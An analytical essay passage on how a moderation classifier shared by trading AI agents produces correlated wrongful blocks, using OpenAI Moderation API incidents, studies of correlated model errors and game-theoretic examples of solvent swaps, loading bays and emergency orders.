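### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

Two incidents at OpenAI show the difference between two problems that are often hard to tell apart in the Fable 5 record. Both involved the company's Moderation API, which scores text for several kinds of harm. The developer's own software then decides which scores are high enough to block.

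According to OpenAI's *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023), the API gave wrong scores from 19 September 2023 until the next morning, when the company reverted to an earlier version. The start time is uncertain because the first notice is timestamped 3:30 a.m. but puts the start at around 3 p.m., so the problem lasted either about 20 hours or more than 31. Reverting fixed the problem, which suggests that a faulty update caused it.

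OpenAI did not state whether the scores were too high or too low. Scores that were too high would have blocked harmless messages across many businesses, while scores that were too low would have let harmful ones through without any agent noticing. The same error can also affect businesses differently, because developers choose their own thresholds. Suppose the fault raised the score of a solvent order from 0.2 to 0.6 for both firms. A firm that blocks at 0.5 would have stopped its order, while a partner that blocks at 0.8 would have shipped.

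The second incident was a partial outage. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) reports that it lasted a little over 36 hours, from 1 to 2 November 2025, and that customers may have seen more errors than usual. OpenAI gave no error rate. Retrying rarely helps after a wrong verdict, but it can work in a partial outage, when some calls return no verdict and others succeed. For example, if one call in five failed and the failures were independent, three attempts would all fail only 0.8% of the time.

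When a verdict is missing, the agent's software gets an error, which ordinary monitoring catches, but a wrong score comes in an otherwise normal response. The consequences of a missing verdict also depend on whether the developer chose to fail open or fail closed. During those 36 hours, one outage could have stopped one trading partner's order and let the other's through if the two had opposite settings.

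Neither notice gives the number of customers affected or describes any damage. The incidents show that both kinds of fault happen in a real shared service and can last more than a working day. Two incidents in just over two years are too few to establish how often such faults occur, and status pages include only what the provider noticed and chose to post.

### Similar mistakes by different models

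There is more systematic research on the related question of whether different language models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

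Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their difficulty was that two very accurate models agree most of the time simply because both are right. They therefore built a measure that subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

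If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right 81% of the time and they will share a wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, their similarity is (90 − 81.3)/(100 − 81.3), or about 0.46. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, not just their final choices. Goel and colleagues applied this measure to many models and found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

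Both studies give the same input to different models, whereas agents behind a shared classifier send different inputs to the same model, so these numbers aren't estimates of *ρ*. If the paint maker and the cleaning firm sent identical texts, the classifier would normally treat them identically. The unknown is how different two texts can be before an error on one stops predicting an error on the other. Comparing one model's verdicts on many related orders could show this.

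Like Knight and Leveson's experiment, the studies support the view that some correlation would remain if the two firms used different providers, so diversification would be only a partial remedy. However, the results may not carry over to moderation classifiers, because Kim and colleagues tested general language models on exam questions and CVs, while moderation classifiers are specialised models that providers deliberately tilt towards blocking.

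The triage study with the correlation of 0.612 comes closer in one respect, since it examined several agents working within one system. But when an agent misjudges a case, it still produces an answer that other agents may correct, whereas a blocked agent may produce nothing to check.

### The missing measurement

No public study seems to have measured how often a shared classifier blocks agents together when they deal with one another. The Fable 5 figures are averages over sessions, tasks or questions, and an average block rate is compatible with any correlation from zero to one. The clustering of blocks by topic also doesn't show how often the classifier blocks both sides of a particular chemicals deal.

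Anthropic probably has the data needed to count joint blocks. When it launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on the model for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services, and said one purpose was to reduce false positives. Someone would still have to work out which sessions belonged to the same deal, because the two firms' agents don't label their conversations by deal. Counting may also become harder because each firm could hold its own half of the record. Under the arrangement Anthropic announced with Fable 5.1, large customers will be able to keep this data in their own cloud storage, where by default the customer does any human review.

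An outside tester could get a first estimate without anyone's logs by writing a few thousand harmless deals in one trade, submitting each side's order separately, and counting how often the classifier blocked one order or both. With a block rate of 1%, 10,000 deals would produce about one joint block if blocks were independent and about 31 if *ρ* were 0.3. The test is best run on the programming interface with the fallback switched off, because in Claude Code, as the testers in June discovered, a switch to the weaker model appears only as a separate entry in the log, and the answer looks like any other.

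## When do simultaneous blocks help agents coordinate, and when do they hurt?

Even without a measured value of *ρ*, arithmetic can show how correlation matters. Suppose that the agents always try to act, whatever the block rate, and that only the correlation between their blocks changes. (Agents that know about the blocks may change their plans, which is a separate problem.) Whether simultaneous blocks help or hurt then depends on how a half-finished job compares with a finished one and with one that never started.

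### Half a deal and a whole one

When two agents both try to act, the first agent's payoff is *u*(both) if both actions go through, *u*(own only) if only its own does, *u*(other only) if only the other's does, and *u*(neither) if the classifier blocks both.

Compared with independent blocks, correlation raises the chance of a joint block by *ρq*(1 − *q*). Each agent's block rate stays at *q*, so the chance that the classifier blocks only the first agent must fall by the same amount, and so must the chance that it blocks only the second. Because the four probabilities add up to one, the chance that both actions go through rises by that amount too. Multiplying each change by its payoff gives

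expected payoff = payoff under independence + *ρq*(1 − *q*)Δ,

where

Δ = *u*(both) − *u*(own only) − *u*(other only) + *u*(neither).

This is elementary probability and needs no data about classifiers. (If the two agents have different block rates, the covariance of their blocks replaces *ρq*(1 − *q*).) Regrouping the terms makes Δ easier to interpret:

Δ = [*u*(both) − *u*(other only)] − [*u*(own only) − *u*(neither)].

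The first bracket is the agent's gain from acting when the other agent acts, and the second is its gain when the other doesn't. If Δ is positive, the two actions are complements (each is worth more alongside the other), and correlation raises the expected payoff. If Δ is negative, they are substitutes, and correlation lowers it.

In the exchange game, delivering gains a firm 4 − 1 = 3 when its partner delivers and loses it 2.5 when its partner doesn't, so Δ = 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. At a block rate of 10%, independent blocks give each firm

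0.81 × 4 + 0.09 × (−2.5) + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 3.105.

Correlation adds *ρ* × 0.09 × 5.5, which brings the payoff to about 3.353 at *ρ* = 0.5 and 3.6 at *ρ* = 1.

The whole gain from full correlation comes from removing half-completed swaps. Independent blocks leave 18 swaps in 100 half-completed. Each firm delivers alone in nine of these and receives free goods in the other nine, for a net loss of 13.5. Under full correlation, nine of the 18 are completed, which earns each firm 36 in total, and the other nine never start, which costs it nothing.

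At realistic block rates, the losses are tiny. With *q* = 0.1%, each firm loses about 0.0095 per swap when blocks are independent and 0.004 when they are fully correlated, on a swap worth 4. Full correlation still cuts the loss by more than half, but a firm that loses one order in a thousand may not care.

The sign of Δ is more robust than its size. Δ is positive whenever each agent prefers a full swap to receiving goods without delivering, and prefers doing nothing to delivering alone. These conditions also make "both deliver" and "neither delivers" equilibria, so correlated blocks help in every game of this type if the agents' intentions are fixed.

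Simultaneous blocks stop helping if a half-completed exchange only moves value from one firm to the other. Suppose a load of drums costs 2.5 to send and is worth 6.5 to whoever receives it, with no angry partner or leftover surplus. A full swap is still worth 4 and delivering alone still costs 2.5, but free goods are now worth 6.5, so Δ = 4 + 2.5 − 6.5 = 0. In a half-swap, a firm is as likely to receive free goods as to deliver alone. (Free goods would also be worth more than an honest swap, so real firms would be tempted to cheat.) In a symmetric deal where doing nothing is worth zero, correlation helps when a half-completed deal is worth less than half of a completed one.

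Economists have already worked out this calculation. In *Increasing Generalized Correlation*, Epstein and Tanny (1980) defined a "correlation-increasing transformation", which moves probability towards outcomes where two quantities are both high or both low, without changing the distribution of either one. Whether a person gains or loses from it depends on the same four terms as in Δ. Epstein and Tanny also proved that a person is indifferent to every such change only if the payoff is a sum of two parts, one for each quantity, as in the lottery with the drums.

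Their results also cover an owner whose agents never deal with each other. Suppose a wholesaler runs two sales agents and cares only about total revenue. If an extra pound is always worth the same to the wholesaler, correlation between the agents' blocks doesn't matter. But if the first few sales pay the rent and the rest are a bonus, the wholesaler is risk-averse. Δ is then negative, because a day when both agents stop hurts the wholesaler more than two days when only one does.

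### When agents get in each other's way

Δ can also be negative because two agents need the same resource. Suppose the paint maker and the cleaning firm both use a loading bay with one free slot on Friday morning, and each agent sends a truck without knowing about the other. If both trucks arrive, neither can unload in time and each firm loses 2. A truck that arrives alone earns its firm 3, and a firm whose truck stays home gets 0. These payoffs, again illustrative, give Δ = −2 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −5.

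Without any blocks, each firm gets −2 every time. At a block rate of 10%, each firm averages −1.35 if blocks are independent and −1.8 if the classifier always blocks both agents together. Wrongful blocks happen to help here, and they help more when only one agent is blocked, because the other firm's truck can then use the bay. When both are blocked, the bay stays empty.

Agents built on language models do clash like this. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested them on the dining philosophers, a computer science puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat. When the agents had to act simultaneously and could not communicate, the five models tested got stuck in between 25% and 90% of runs, compared with 13% for agents that chose random legal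 moves. Each sample was small (20 or 30 runs), and runs that ran out of time also counted as stuck.

Identical agents tend to make the same move at the same time, so anything that makes them differ can help. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst performer, got stuck in 90% of runs at first, but in none of 20 runs after Hasan and BusiReddyGari told its agents to sometimes wait a turn or two before reaching for a fork.

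That experiment didn't involve a classifier, but a block that delays one agent at random should work much like the instruction to wait. A block that delays all five agents would not, because they would all reach for their forks together one turn later. The same applies to the loading bay if a block delays a truck by an hour instead of cancelling it. Suppose that when only one truck is late, the punctual firm still earns 3 and the late one earns 1 from a worse slot. When both are late, they clash an hour later and lose 2 each. Δ is now −2 − 3 − 1 − 2 = −8. At *q* = 10%, independent delays give an average of −1.28, while fully correlated delays give −2, the same as no delays.

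### How the default can reverse the sign

The delay changed the size of Δ without changing anything about the agents or the classifier. A different default can also change its sign.

Suppose both firms in the solvent swap have set up a fallback, so a weaker model writes any order that the classifier blocks. The drums now leave either way, but the weaker model sometimes gets the paperwork wrong. Each agent also checks the other's paperwork, and the stronger model nearly always catches the mistakes. Say that the swap is worth 4 to each firm if both agents stay on the stronger model, 3.8 if one falls back, and only 1 if both do, because then nobody notices that the wrong drums are on the truck. Then

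Δ = 4 − 3.8 − 3.8 + 1 = −2.6.

With silence as the default, Δ was 5.5. At a block rate of 10%, the two defaults compare as follows:

| What follows a block | Payoff, independent blocks | Payoff, blocks always together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.105 | 3.6 |
| A weaker model, with each agent checking the other | 3.934 | 3.7 |

The fallback gives better results in both columns, so this is not a reason to avoid it. But after installing one, a firm should prefer that its blocks not coincide with its partner's, whereas before it should have preferred that they did.

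Correlated blocking can still help when blocked agents fall back to a weaker model. If the weaker model words its orders differently and the stronger model misreads them, two weak agents may understand each other better than a mixed pair. With payoffs of 4 for two strong agents, 3 for two weak ones and 1 for a mixed pair, Δ = 4 − 1 − 1 + 3 = 5, so correlation helps. Before choosing a fallback, an operator should find out whether one strong agent is enough to make a deal work or one weak agent is enough to ruin it.

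A third possibility is that only one firm has a fallback. Suppose a weaker model competently writes any order the paint maker has blocked, so its order always goes out, while the cleaning firm's software sends nothing after a block. The paint maker then gets 4 when the cleaning firm's order goes through and −2.5 when it doesn't. Blocks on the paint maker's order don't affect either firm's payoff, so Δ is zero for both and correlation no longer protects them. At *q* = 10%, the paint maker averages 3.35 and the cleaning firm 3.7. The paint maker does worse despite its fallback because it delivers alone whenever the cleaning firm is blocked.

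### Jobs that need everyone, and jobs that need anyone

With more than two agents, the clearest cases are a job that needs every agent to get through and a job that needs only one.

Simultaneous blocks help when a task needs every agent to act. Suppose a shipment needs confirmation from ten agents, including a supplier, a haulier, an insurer and a customs broker, and the classifier blocks each agent 2% of the time. If the blocks are independent, all ten agents confirm with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%. If the classifier always blocks all ten or none, the shipment succeeds 98% of the time. On average, 9.8 agents confirm in both cases. But when a shipment fails because of independent blocks, about nine of the ten agents have typically already done their part, and that work is wasted. When all ten are blocked together, no work is wasted because no agent has started.

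Simultaneous blocks hurt when only one of several agents needs to succeed. Suppose solvent has spilled at a paint maker's warehouse and three agents each try to order absorbent from a different supplier. Any one order is enough. If each order has a 10% chance of being blocked and the blocks are independent, all three fail 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. If the orders are always blocked together, all three fail 10% of the time, and the second and third agents add nothing. Simultaneous blocks are quite likely here because all three agents are describing the same chemical spill.

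For correlations in between, the table adds the mixture and beta-binomial models.

| | Independent | Mixture, *ρ* = 0.3 | Beta-binomial, *ρ* = 0.3 | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must act (*q* = 2%): job succeeds | 81.7% | 86.6% | 91.7% | 98% |
| Any of three is enough (*q* = 10%): job fails | 0.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% | 10% |

The two models give the same direction for the effect but different sizes. Even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of the three backups, since the failure rate of 2% or 3% is 19 to 31 times what it would be if failures were independent.

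Reliability engineers call these arrangements series and parallel systems. Huseby and Dahl's lecture notes for *STK3405*, a University of Oslo course, show that wrongly assuming that components fail independently makes a series system look less reliable than it is. The same assumption makes a parallel system look more reliable than it is, which is more dangerous because people rely on parallel systems as backups when something else has already failed.

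Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calls this contrast "dependence duality". Li tested systems in which a language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. Across six open models and two datasets, the errors of the two stages had an average correlation of about 0.3. If each stage fails 5% of the time, that correlation lowers the chance that at least one fails from 9.75% to 8.33%, but raises the chance that both fail from 0.25% to 1.67%.

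Li also paired the first stage of one model with the second stage of another, and the correlation stayed about the same. If moderation classifiers behave similarly, moving one of the three emergency buyers to another provider would only partly solve the problem.

### Why positive correlation is not always enough

A general rule from economic work on supermodular functions covers both kinds of job. A function is supermodular if raising any one input adds at least as much when the other inputs are high as when they are low, which extends the idea of complements beyond two agents. *Beyond Correlation* (Meyer and Strulovici, 2013) showed that one pattern of outcomes is better than another for every supermodular payoff exactly when a series of small steps turns the second into the first. Each step makes matched outcomes between two variables more likely and mismatched ones less likely, as correlation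 did for the two firms, while keeping each variable's own probabilities the same.

The condition is much simpler when outcomes are yes-or-no, as blocks are, and the payoff depends only on how many agents get through. According to Meyer and Strulovici's *Increasing Interdependence of Multivariate Distributions* (2011), the payoff must then be convex in that number, meaning that each additional agent adds at least as much as the one before. The ten-agent shipment meets this condition, since the first nine confirmations add nothing and the tenth adds everything. The emergency order is the reverse, because the first agent to get through adds everything and the rest add nothing. A job that needs more than one agent but not all of them fits neither pattern, and correlation can help it at one block rate and hurt it at another.

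Pairwise correlation alone determines neither the size nor the direction of the effect. Li constructs two cases in which three components each fail half the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.08. In the first case, all three work 27% of the time and all three fail 4% of the time. In the second, all three work 4% of the time and all three fail 27% of the time. If the components were independent, each figure would be 12.5%. The same positive correlation therefore makes both a series system, which needs all three components, and a parallel system, which needs only one, more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second.

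Li's result about series and parallel systems therefore requires a stronger property called association, which means that any two quantities that can only rise as more components fail are never negatively correlated. The mixture and beta-binomial models both have this property. *Beyond Correlation* has a similar condition for shocks that affect many variables at once. Meyer and Strulovici report that their result can fail unless the shock pushes every variable in the same direction.

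An outage that makes the classifier fail closed meets that condition, but retraining may not. Suppose an update makes the classifier stricter about acetone and more lenient about isopropyl alcohol. The update affects both firms at once but makes their blocks less likely to coincide, so *ρ* can become negative. At a block rate of 10%, the lowest possible value is −1/9, which occurs when the classifier never blocks both sides of a swap. The expected payoff is then 3.05, compared with 3.105 under independence, so sharing a classifier would hurt the two firms slightly even though their blocks have a common cause.

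The effect also depends on whose blocks coincide. Both firms in a swap benefit when the classifier blocks them together, but the haulier that serves fifty such swaps has to rebook every truck that didn't leave. If it can handle a few cancellations a day but not fifty, its costs rise faster than the number of cancelled swaps. Meyer and Strulovici describe the same problem with banks, where each additional failure does more damage than the last, so joint failures are worse than scattered ones. The haulier would like the classifier to block both sides of one swap together but to treat different swaps independently. A classifier outage blocks both sides of each swap together, but it also stops all fifty swaps at once.

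## How does correlation change the equilibria of a single encounter?

An agent that knows about the blocks may decide not to deliver. If it expects to deliver alone too often, it will keep its drums, and a partner that foresees this will keep its own. Correlation then affects what the agents choose, which can matter far more than the few tenths of a point it added to the swap when both agents always tried to deliver. Suppose both agents know *q* and *ρ*, deal with each other once, and choose before either order reaches the classifier.

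### When delivering is still worth the risk

In the exchange game, delivering pays when the chance that the partner's drums arrive is above 5/11. With blocks, two things have to go right: the partner has to try, with probability *x*, and its order has to pass the classifier. The risk that matters at the classifier is the one-sided block risk, *e* = *q*(1 − *ρ*), and not the block rate itself. If the classifier blocks the paint maker's order, the drums stay in the warehouse whatever its agent chose. The choice makes a difference only when the order goes out, so the agent should ask how often its partner is blocked in those cases. Delivering therefore pays when

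*x*(1 − *e*) > 5/11.

If the partner is certain to try, *x* = 1, and delivering is a best reply as long as *e* is at most 6/11 (about 0.545). Above that, "both deliver" is no longer an equilibrium. If the partner is equally likely to try or not, *x* = 1/2, and delivering is better only if *e* is below 1/11 (about 0.091). Above that, "neither delivers" becomes the risk-dominant equilibrium.

| Block rate *q* | Correlation *ρ* | One-sided risk *e* | Is "both deliver" an equilibrium? | Risk-dominant action |
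|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% | Yes | Deliver |
| 10% | 0 | 10% | Yes | Do not deliver |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5% | Yes | Deliver |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | Yes | Do not deliver |
| 50% | 0.9 | 5% | Yes | Deliver |
| 60% | 0 | 60% | No | Do not deliver |
| 60% | 0.5 | 30% | Yes | Do not deliver |

At a block rate of 10%, agents that follow risk dominance switch from not trying to trying at a correlation of only 0.09. For these agents, raising *ρ* from 0 to 0.5 increases each firm's payoff from 0 to about 3.35 per swap, because neither agent tries when blocks are independent. If the agents always tried, the same change would add about 0.25.

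The table also shows that two very different classifiers can give the agents the same incentive to try. With *q* = 10% and *ρ* = 0.5, each firm averages about 3.35 if both try. With *q* = 50% and *ρ* = 0.9, it averages about 1.86, but *e* is 5% in both cases. Relaxing a classifier can therefore make wary agents stop trying. Suppose an update to the second classifier cuts the block rate from 50% to 15% but leaves the remaining blocks independent. The swap is now worth more to two agents that keep trying (about 2.70 each), but *e* has risen from 5% to 15%, so wary agents stop.

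Blocks easily reverse risk dominance in the exchange game because delivering was only narrowly risk-dominant to begin with. In a similar game where delivering is the better choice when the partner's drums are more than *p*\* likely to arrive, "both deliver" is an equilibrium up to a block rate of *e* = 1 − *p*\* and risk-dominant up to *e* = 1 − 2*p*\*. At a block rate of 0.1%, blocks can reverse risk dominance only if *p*\* is between 49.95% and 50%. Few deals fall in that range, so the correlation will rarely decide what agents choose in ordinary traffic. It matters more for trades that the classifier blocks often.

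Risk dominance is also only one way to predict which equilibrium agents will play. *A "Trembling Hand Perfect" Equilibrium for a Certain Class of Mean Field Games* (Graber, 2025) points out that such selection principles are not unique and that each is a modelling choice. At *q* = 10% with independent blocks, "both deliver" is still an equilibrium, and two agents that have just agreed on a swap may well trust each other enough to play it, since each needs to be only 50.5% sure that the other will try to deliver.

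### A volunteer that withdraws

Correlation has the opposite effect on agents that back each other up. Suppose solvent spills in a warehouse that the paint maker and the cleaning firm share. Either firm's agent can order absorbent, and one order is enough. The absorbent is worth 100 to each firm. Trying to order it costs a firm 5 even if the classifier blocks the order, because an employee has to inspect the spill first.

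If the paint maker's agent is already going to order, the cleaning firm's order helps only when the classifier blocks the paint maker's and lets the cleaning firm's through. It is therefore worth

100*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *ρ*)

to the cleaning firm. At *q* = 10%, that is 9 if blocks are independent, which justifies the cost of 5. At *ρ* = 0.5 it is 4.5, so the cleaning firm's agent withdraws.

With two independent orders, the warehouse gets no absorbent 1% of the time. If both agents still ordered at *ρ* = 0.5, this would rise to 5.5%. But the cleaning firm's agent stops ordering at *ρ* = 4/9, leaving only the paint maker's order. The failure rate jumps from 5% to 10% at that point and is still 10% at *ρ* = 0.5.

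The jump to a 10% failure rate assumes that one agent knows the other is ordering. If neither knows what the other will do, there is also an equilibrium in which each orders with probability 99.4%, and the failure rate is only about 5.6%. So the jump is most likely when the agents can see each other's plans or have a fixed order of responsibility. People usually set up these arrangements to make emergencies run more smoothly.

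Withdrawing is sensible for the cleaning firm but bad for the two firms together. At *ρ* = 0.5, the cleaning firm's order would cost 5 and be worth 4.5 to each firm, or 9 in total. If a single company owned the warehouse and both agents, and the absorbent was worth a total of 100 to it, the company would be right to drop the backup.

### Mistakes that are independent, and mistakes that are not

Game theorists have long used small mistakes to decide which equilibria are believable. The best-known test is trembling-hand perfection, which Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, introduced. It works in three steps:

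1. Change the game so that every agent takes every available action with at least some tiny probability, independently of the other agents' slips.
2. Find an equilibrium of the changed game.
3. Let the tiny probabilities shrink to zero. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if, for at least one way of shrinking them, the equilibria of the changed games approach it.

Both equilibria of the exchange game pass Selten's test. An agent loses 3 by leaving "both deliver" and 2.5 by leaving "neither delivers", and a tiny chance of a mistake can't offset either loss. The firms therefore can't use the test to predict which equilibrium will occur. The thresholds for *e* come from block rates large enough to change the payoffs noticeably, whereas the mistakes in Selten's test are vanishingly rare.

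With two agents, correlation between such rare mistakes makes no difference to the test, because each agent has only one partner whose mistakes it needs to consider. In this case, an equilibrium is perfect exactly when it is undominated, according to *Trembling hand perfection is NP-hard* (2008). An action is dominated if some alternative does at least as well whatever the others do, and better in at least one case. With three agents, each also has to consider whether the other two will make mistakes at the same time.

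*Refinements and Higher Order Beliefs* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) gives a three-player game in which correlation is decisive. Its payoffs fit a haulier deciding whether to hire a driver on the day of the solvent swap. Both firms want to send their drums and always try. If both orders go out, the work exactly covers the driver's wages, so the haulier earns 0. If only one goes out, the haulier earns 1 because someone has to bring the stranded drums back. If neither goes out, it pays the driver for nothing and loses 1. Without a driver, it gets 0 in every case.

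When nothing goes wrong, the haulier doesn't care whether it hires, so even the rarest mistakes settle the matter. Hiring earns

P(exactly one order blocked) − P(both blocked).

If mistakes are independent and rare, one firm erring alone is far more common than both erring together, so the haulier should hire. Kajii and Morris show that hiring remains the right choice for every pattern of independent mistakes as their probability goes to zero, but not if the two firms always err together, however rarely. If the haulier's own decision doesn't go through the classifier, the formulas for blocks imply that hiring is worthwhile as long as *ρ* is below about 2/3 when *q* is tiny, or 0.63 when *q* is 10%. At *q* = 10%, the haulier's average payoff from hiring is 0.17 with independent blocks, 0.035 at *ρ* = 0.5 and −0.1 at *ρ* = 1.

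So a haulier that assumed independence would hire for a kind of day that never happens. Kajii and Morris also identify exactly which outcomes each kind of mistake can support. In every row of the table, the mistakes eventually vanish, but until they do, every combination of mistakes must be possible.

| Kind of mistake | Outcomes that some pattern of such mistakes supports |
|---|---|
| Always independent | Perfect equilibria |
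| Possibly correlated, but agents choose independently once the mistakes have vanished | All undominated equilibria |
| Possibly correlated, and agents may go on acting on related information afterwards | All undominated correlated equilibria |

In a correlated equilibrium, agents act on related signals. Allowing correlation lets more outcomes pass the test. For example, not hiring is an undominated equilibrium of the haulier's game, but independent mistakes can never support it.

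Other versions of the test allow some correlation but restrict it. Myerson's version, for example, requires mistakes by larger groups to be vanishingly rare compared with mistakes by smaller ones. A shared classifier violates this requirement whenever *ρ* is above zero. As *q* shrinks, joint blocks remain *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times as common as blocks that hit only the paint maker, so both are equally common at *ρ* = 0.5.

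*Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (Kline, Huang and Man, 2025) drops Myerson's rule and puts the noise in a single source that sends recommendations to all the players, so one fault at the source can affect several players at once. In a three-player game that Myerson analysed, his rule leaves one acceptable outcome, with payoffs of 1, 1 and 2. Noise from a common source can also support an outcome with payoffs of 3, 3 and 1.

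A common source of noise can also rule out some outcomes. Kline and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which two players hold contradictory beliefs about what a third is doing, and each would change its action if it held the other's belief. Separate mistakes can sustain that disagreement, but a common source can't, because both players derive their beliefs from the same noise. Similarly, two agents that know they share a classifier can't justify their plans by making different assumptions about how it fails.

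A deal with several steps raises a further problem, because one agent's mistakes may be related to each other. Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, study games in which a mediator recommends each move as the game reaches it and players occasionally fail to follow. Their equilibrium requires players to act sensibly even at points they would reach only by mistake, such as when the promised drums don't arrive and the cleaning firm has to respond. They prove that such an equilibrium always exists and that a computer can find one in polynomial time, so the computing time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the game.

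In that model, recommendations can be correlated, but mistakes are independent at every decision point. This doesn't fit a classifier that usually gives a resent request the same verdict. Suppose the paint maker's agent has a 10% chance of being blocked and resends the order after a block. The order would get through 99% of the time if mistakes were independent, but only 90% of the time if the classifier repeated its verdict. A plan that has the cleaning firm hold its truck for a second attempt may therefore work well in the model but waste the firm's afternoon in practice.

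### Errors that only go one way

In all these tests, a tremble can lead a player to take any action by mistake, but a block can only stop an action. As a result, bad equilibria that Selten's test would eliminate can survive under blocking.

Suppose a shipment leaves only if both firms' agents approve it. Each firm gets 1 if the shipment leaves and 0 if it doesn't, and approving is free. "Neither approves" is an equilibrium, because one approval alone achieves nothing. Selten's test rules out this equilibrium, because approving is strictly better than not approving if there is any chance that the other agent approves by accident.

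Blocks give the agents no such reason to change. If neither agent intends to approve, the classifier has nothing to block, and no approval happens by accident, so the bad equilibrium survives at every block rate and every correlation. Some results, including the table of conditions from Kajii and Morris, rely on mistakes in all directions, so they can't be applied to blocks without checking which mistakes they need.

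The direction of the error matters even more in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026), which studies the stag hunt. In this game, which has the same structure as the solvent swap, two hunters can cooperate to catch a stag or play safe and catch hares alone. Kuhle's result initially seems reassuring for the two firms. Each player prepares an action, gets a noisy look at the other's preparations, and then goes ahead or calls for a new round of preparation. Nothing happens until both go ahead. If the players can observe each other accurately enough and another round reduces their payoffs little enough, small mistakes lead them to the better outcome almost every time, even when playing safe is risk-dominant.

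Suppose two players both play safe, but now and then one of them prepares for the stag by mistake and goes through with it. The other can take advantage of this by preparing for the stag every time and going ahead only when the partner appears to have done the same. If delay reduces payoffs only slightly, waiting for such a chance is better than settling for hares, so playing safe is no longer stable.

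A shared classifier can't produce the mistakes this argument depends on, because it never makes an uncooperative agent cooperate. An agent's own language model might produce them, since its choices vary slightly between runs. The classifier also acts after the last inspection, so two purchasing agents could check each other's paperwork perfectly, both go ahead, and still have one release order blocked on its way to the warehouse. Kuhle's players are safe because each can veto the whole hunt, but blocking one order doesn't stop the other.

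### What a block tells an agent

Agents can also learn from a block or the absence of one. Once its order has passed, the paint maker's agent can lower, from *q* to *e*, its estimate of the risk that a willing partner is blocked.

The standard theory of such signals is Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows, then tells each agent only its own recommended action. Kline and colleagues call the distribution a correlated equilibrium if each agent does best by following its recommendation, given that the others follow theirs.

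In the loading bay example, there is one free slot. Two trucks that arrive together lose 2 each, and a lone truck earns 3. If each agent decides independently at random, in equilibrium each sends its truck 60% of the time and earns 0 on average. A mediator can raise each firm's average to 1.5 by tossing a coin and telling one agent to go and the other to stay. Both agents follow the advice willingly, because an agent told to stay knows that the other truck will take the slot.

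A shared classifier can resemble such a mediator. Suppose that both firms try to deliver, *q* = 10%, and the classifier always blocks both orders or neither. The result is a mix of full swaps and no swaps. A mediator could have recommended the same mix, and both agents would have obeyed. An agent told not to deliver would know that its partner had received the same message.

The resemblance breaks down at lower correlations because a block stops the agent from delivering as well as informing it. An agent whose order is blocked should expect its partner's drums to arrive with probability (1 − *q*)(1 − *ρ*), and it would rather deliver if that probability is above 5/11. With independent blocks at *q* = 10%, the probability is 90%, so an agent would ignore a mediator's advice not to deliver, but it cannot override a block. At that *q*, the executed actions form a correlated equilibrium only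 if *ρ* is at least about 0.495, although the classifier imposes them at any correlation.

Correlation affects the paint maker's best choice if one of its employees can phone the warehouse after a block and release the harmless order by hand, while the cleaning firm has no such option. With independent blocks, calling gives the paint maker an average payoff of 3.35, compared with 0.9 for doing nothing. If the classifier always blocks both orders together, calling gives it −2.5, because the other drums will not arrive. At *ρ* = 0.5, the two options are almost equal, at 0.425 for calling and 0.45 for doing nothing. If the cleaning firm could also phone, both firms should call whatever the correlation, provided each expects the other to do so.

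A mediator also chooses its signals to suit the game. In the loading bay, it would send one truck and stop the other, but a shared classifier tends to give both agents the same verdict, and at *ρ* = 1 it always does.

### Public and private doubt

So far, the agents have known *q* and *ρ* exactly. In practice, a provider may retrain its classifier without publishing the new block rate, so each agent has to estimate it. How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether the agents share it or each have their own.

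The usual tool for this problem is the global game, in which each player sees the payoffs with a little private noise. As Kajii and Morris recount, Carlsson and van Damme showed in 1993 that in such a game with two players and two actions, only the risk-dominant equilibrium remains as the noise vanishes. Their reasoning also applies to the solvent swap after an unannounced update if each agent tests the new classifier with its own messages and gets an estimate of *e* that is wrong by a percentage point or two.

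1. An agent whose estimate is clearly above 54.5% does not deliver, even if it is certain that its partner will try.
2. An agent with an estimate of 54% would deliver only if it were about 99% sure that its partner would try. But the partner's estimate could easily be above 54.5%, so this agent doesn't deliver either.
3. An agent at 53% now has to worry about partners at 54%, and so on downwards. At each step, the partner's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so the agent can't count on much more than an even chance that the partner will try.
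4. The chain stops at about 9.1%, where an even chance is enough.

If the true risk is 30%, neither agent delivers. If the provider had published that figure, "both deliver" would still have been an equilibrium, and the firms could have kept swapping. Below 9.1%, the argument doesn't show that the agents must deliver, because even at *e* = 0 an agent does better to keep its drums if its partner won't try. Carlsson and van Damme get a single answer because in their model each action is the best choice at some signals, whatever the other player does.

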